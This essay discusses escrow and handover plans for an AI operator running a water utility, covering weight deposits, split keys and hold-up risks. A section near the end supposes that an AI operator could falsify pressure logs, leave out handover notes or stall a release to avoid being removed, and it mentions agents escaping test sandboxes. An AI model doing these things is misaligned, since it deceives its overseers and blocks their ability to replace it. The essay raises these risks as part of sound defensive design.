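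Parke reports in *Thames Water warns High Court it will ‘most likely’ plunge into administration* that Thames Water's lenders agreed to provide another £2.4 billion to keep the company running until the autumn of 2027. In late November, the company told the High Court that it would most likely enter special administration if the court blocked its plan to delay some debts.

An insolvency trigger would be even less useful against an AI provider that was holding up the utility, because the money the provider extracted would move it further from insolvency.

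### The operator of last resort

In 2021, the British government replaced a rail operator that was still running trains. London & South Eastern Railway ran the Southeastern services under a government contract. An investigation found that since 2014 it had failed to declare more than £25 million of public money that it should have returned. On 28 September, the government announced that the services would transfer on 17 October to its operator of last resort, a state-owned company that steps in when a rail franchise ends without an immediate replacement.

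Fares, tickets and services stayed the same, and the change did not affect frontline jobs, according to the government's announcement, *Government takes over running of LSER services*. The operator of last resort was also experienced, since it already ran two other rail services, LNER and Northern.

The government recovered the £25 million, but the company owed that money anyway, so it doesn't measure the cost of the takeover. A published figure for that cost is hard to find.

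The timing made the removal much easier. Railway Gazette reports that the company's contract ended on 16 October and that the government could have extended it to March 2022. The government only had to decline the extension, and the new operator started the next morning. Removing the company a year earlier might well have led to a long argument about whether the breach was serious enough to justify it.

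For the water utility, this case is more encouraging than Bulb's, because the operator was working normally and had quietly taken money. But the trains could run without the company that had managed them. The utility would need software that works without its provider and a team that already knows how to run it.

### Staff, servers and money

Bulb's staff knew how to run Bulb, but the engineers who understand the AI operator work for the provider. If the provider collapses, the utility might hire a few of them, but in a dispute over fees, the provider will probably tell them to stay away. The utility could train two or three of its own engineers on the system each year, or pay an outside firm to keep a team ready.

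Getting servers could be a bigger obstacle. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) notes that the most advanced models usually need data-centre-scale hardware. A small model trained only to run pumps might fit on a few machines in the utility's building. For anything larger, the utility would have to reserve computing capacity from a company other than the one that hosts its provider.

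The invented utility would also need cash on the day of the takeover. Claudia Koon Ghee Wee's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* (2026) calls the shortage of usable money at that point the "continuity-funding gap". In October 2022, when a court ordered the liquidation of UKCloud, a cloud company that served British public bodies, the government provided £20 million in working capital. By February 2023 the company's services had ended and its customers had moved, reportedly without unexpected disruption. The utility would need an extra 9 million over nine months, and might struggle to borrow that much during a dispute with its main supplier.

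Neither Escode's guide nor Codekeeper's gives an example of a customer running a large AI model after an escrow release. NCC Group, which sells escrow to British public bodies, offers them the right to keep using the software after one. These offers show that a utility can buy an AI escrow contract in 2026, but because they are sales material, they are weak evidence that a takeover would succeed.

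### Why a provider might refuse to deposit weights

A provider has good security reasons to keep its model's weights private. Unlike a stolen password, stolen weights can't be revoked once the theft is discovered. The thief can also train away the model's safeguards, and the provider can't suspend anyone who misuses the stolen copy. When Anthropic had to shut off Fable 5 for everyone, it could do so within hours because it controlled all access to the model.

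Each extra copy of the weights has to be protected from theft. If the provider and ten customers' custodians each kept one copy, and each copy had a 1% chance of being stolen each year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 10% a year (1 − 0.99¹¹). If the ten customers instead shared a single vault, under a type of agreement that Escode offers, the chance would be about 2%. Custodians may also be easier targets than a large AI company. If the model could help someone attack other infrastructure, most of the harm from a theft would fall on people who had nothing to do with the utility.

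For the most capable general models, these reasons probably outweigh one utility's interest in cheaper renewals. They are weaker for a model that can only schedule pumps. A provider could use security as an excuse to stay hard to replace, so it should have to explain what a thief could do with the particular model.

Protected hardware might reduce the conflict. *TRUCE* (2024) describes a way to test a model without showing it to the tester. The owner encrypts the weights so that only a protected part of a computer can decrypt them, and only the test results leave that part. A custodian could hold a model in the same form and run it for the utility without being able to read it. But *TRUCE* was designed for tests of limited length, while a waterworks would need the model to run continuously. The utility would also depend on whoever makes and hosts the protected hardware.

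Withholding the weights from custodians doesn't make the weights safe either. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites research showing that attackers can sometimes extract weights from models already in use.

The simplest solution is to build the AI operator on a model whose weights are already public. The provider would then have to deposit only the plant's configuration and the results of its own additional training. Such a model may run the pumps less well, so the utility would have to decide how much performance to give up to make leaving the provider easier.

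### Splitting the key

Escrow adds a custodian, which could also hold up the utility. If the provider has stopped the service, the release saves the utility 51 − 33 = 18 million. A custodian with sole control of the release could demand up to that amount, and would get 9 million if the two split it evenly. Its contract would forbid this, but the utility might not have time to go to court.

The utility can avoid depending on one custodian by dividing the key to the deposit among five holders so that any three can open it. Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. Someone puts it in the formula 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*² and gives the five holders the results for *x* = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The first three holders can recover the key by working backwards. Their numbers rise by 9 and then by 13, and the rise grows by 4 each time, so the rise before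 that was 5 and the key is 12 − 5 = 7. Two holders can't do this, because many different curves pass through two points. Real systems use very large numbers and a different kind of arithmetic so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

If each holder is reachable with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance of reaching at least three is:

0.95⁵ + 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 + 10 × 0.95³ × 0.05² ≈ 0.999

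If each of the five holders would independently misuse a key with probability 0.05, the chance that three or more would do so is about 0.1%. With a single holder, the utility could open the deposit 95% of the time, but the chance of misuse would be 5%. Requiring all five keys would make misuse almost impossible, but the utility could open the deposit only 77% of the time.

Both figures get worse when holders have something in common:

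| The five holders | Release available | Three or more misuse their keys |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Two always act together | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| One cause affects all five 2% of the time | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Three always act together | 95.0% | 5.0% |

In every row, each holder is still individually reachable 95% of the time and misuses a key 5% of the time. If one company buys three of the holders, the utility is back to a single custodian, even though the contract still lists five. The common cause could also be a network failure that cuts off all five, or a government order for all five to open the vault. The utility should therefore choose holders with different owners, in different places, and preferably under different laws.

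The provider might ask to hold one of the five keys. If it withholds its key in a dispute, the utility needs three of the other four holders, and it can reach at least three of them 98.6% of the time. Dividing control among five holders also gives them some hold-up power. When exactly two are unreachable, which happens about 2% of the time, each of the remaining three can block the release and demand payment.

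Whoever assembles the key from three holders' shares can keep a copy, so the holders need to replace the key after every release or drill.

### Keeping the AI operator out

The AI operator must not administer the escrow, because the escrow exists partly so that the operator can be removed. If the operator controlled the daily copying, it could leave out the notes that a successor needs. If triggers were judged by its own logs, it could report normal pressure in a district where the taps were dry. It could also delay a release by raising repeated technical queries.

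An AI operator could cause these problems even if it is not trying to stay in service. A fault that stopped the pumps could also stop the release, so the utility would lose the pumps and its means of taking back control at the same time. The utility also has to test that the escrow is isolated from the operator's network, because OpenAI's agents have escaped from restricted test environments.

The AI operator can still help write the documentation, as long as people or a separate system check it. Independent pressure gauges should supply the evidence for triggers. The key holders also shouldn't all ask the same AI model whether a trigger has occurred, because if three of them follow its advice, it effectively controls three keys.

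The custodian should run the copying itself, with a simple program that can read the operator's files but not change them. It should also keep older versions, because a corrupted update could otherwise replace the last working copy without anyone noticing until the utility needed it.
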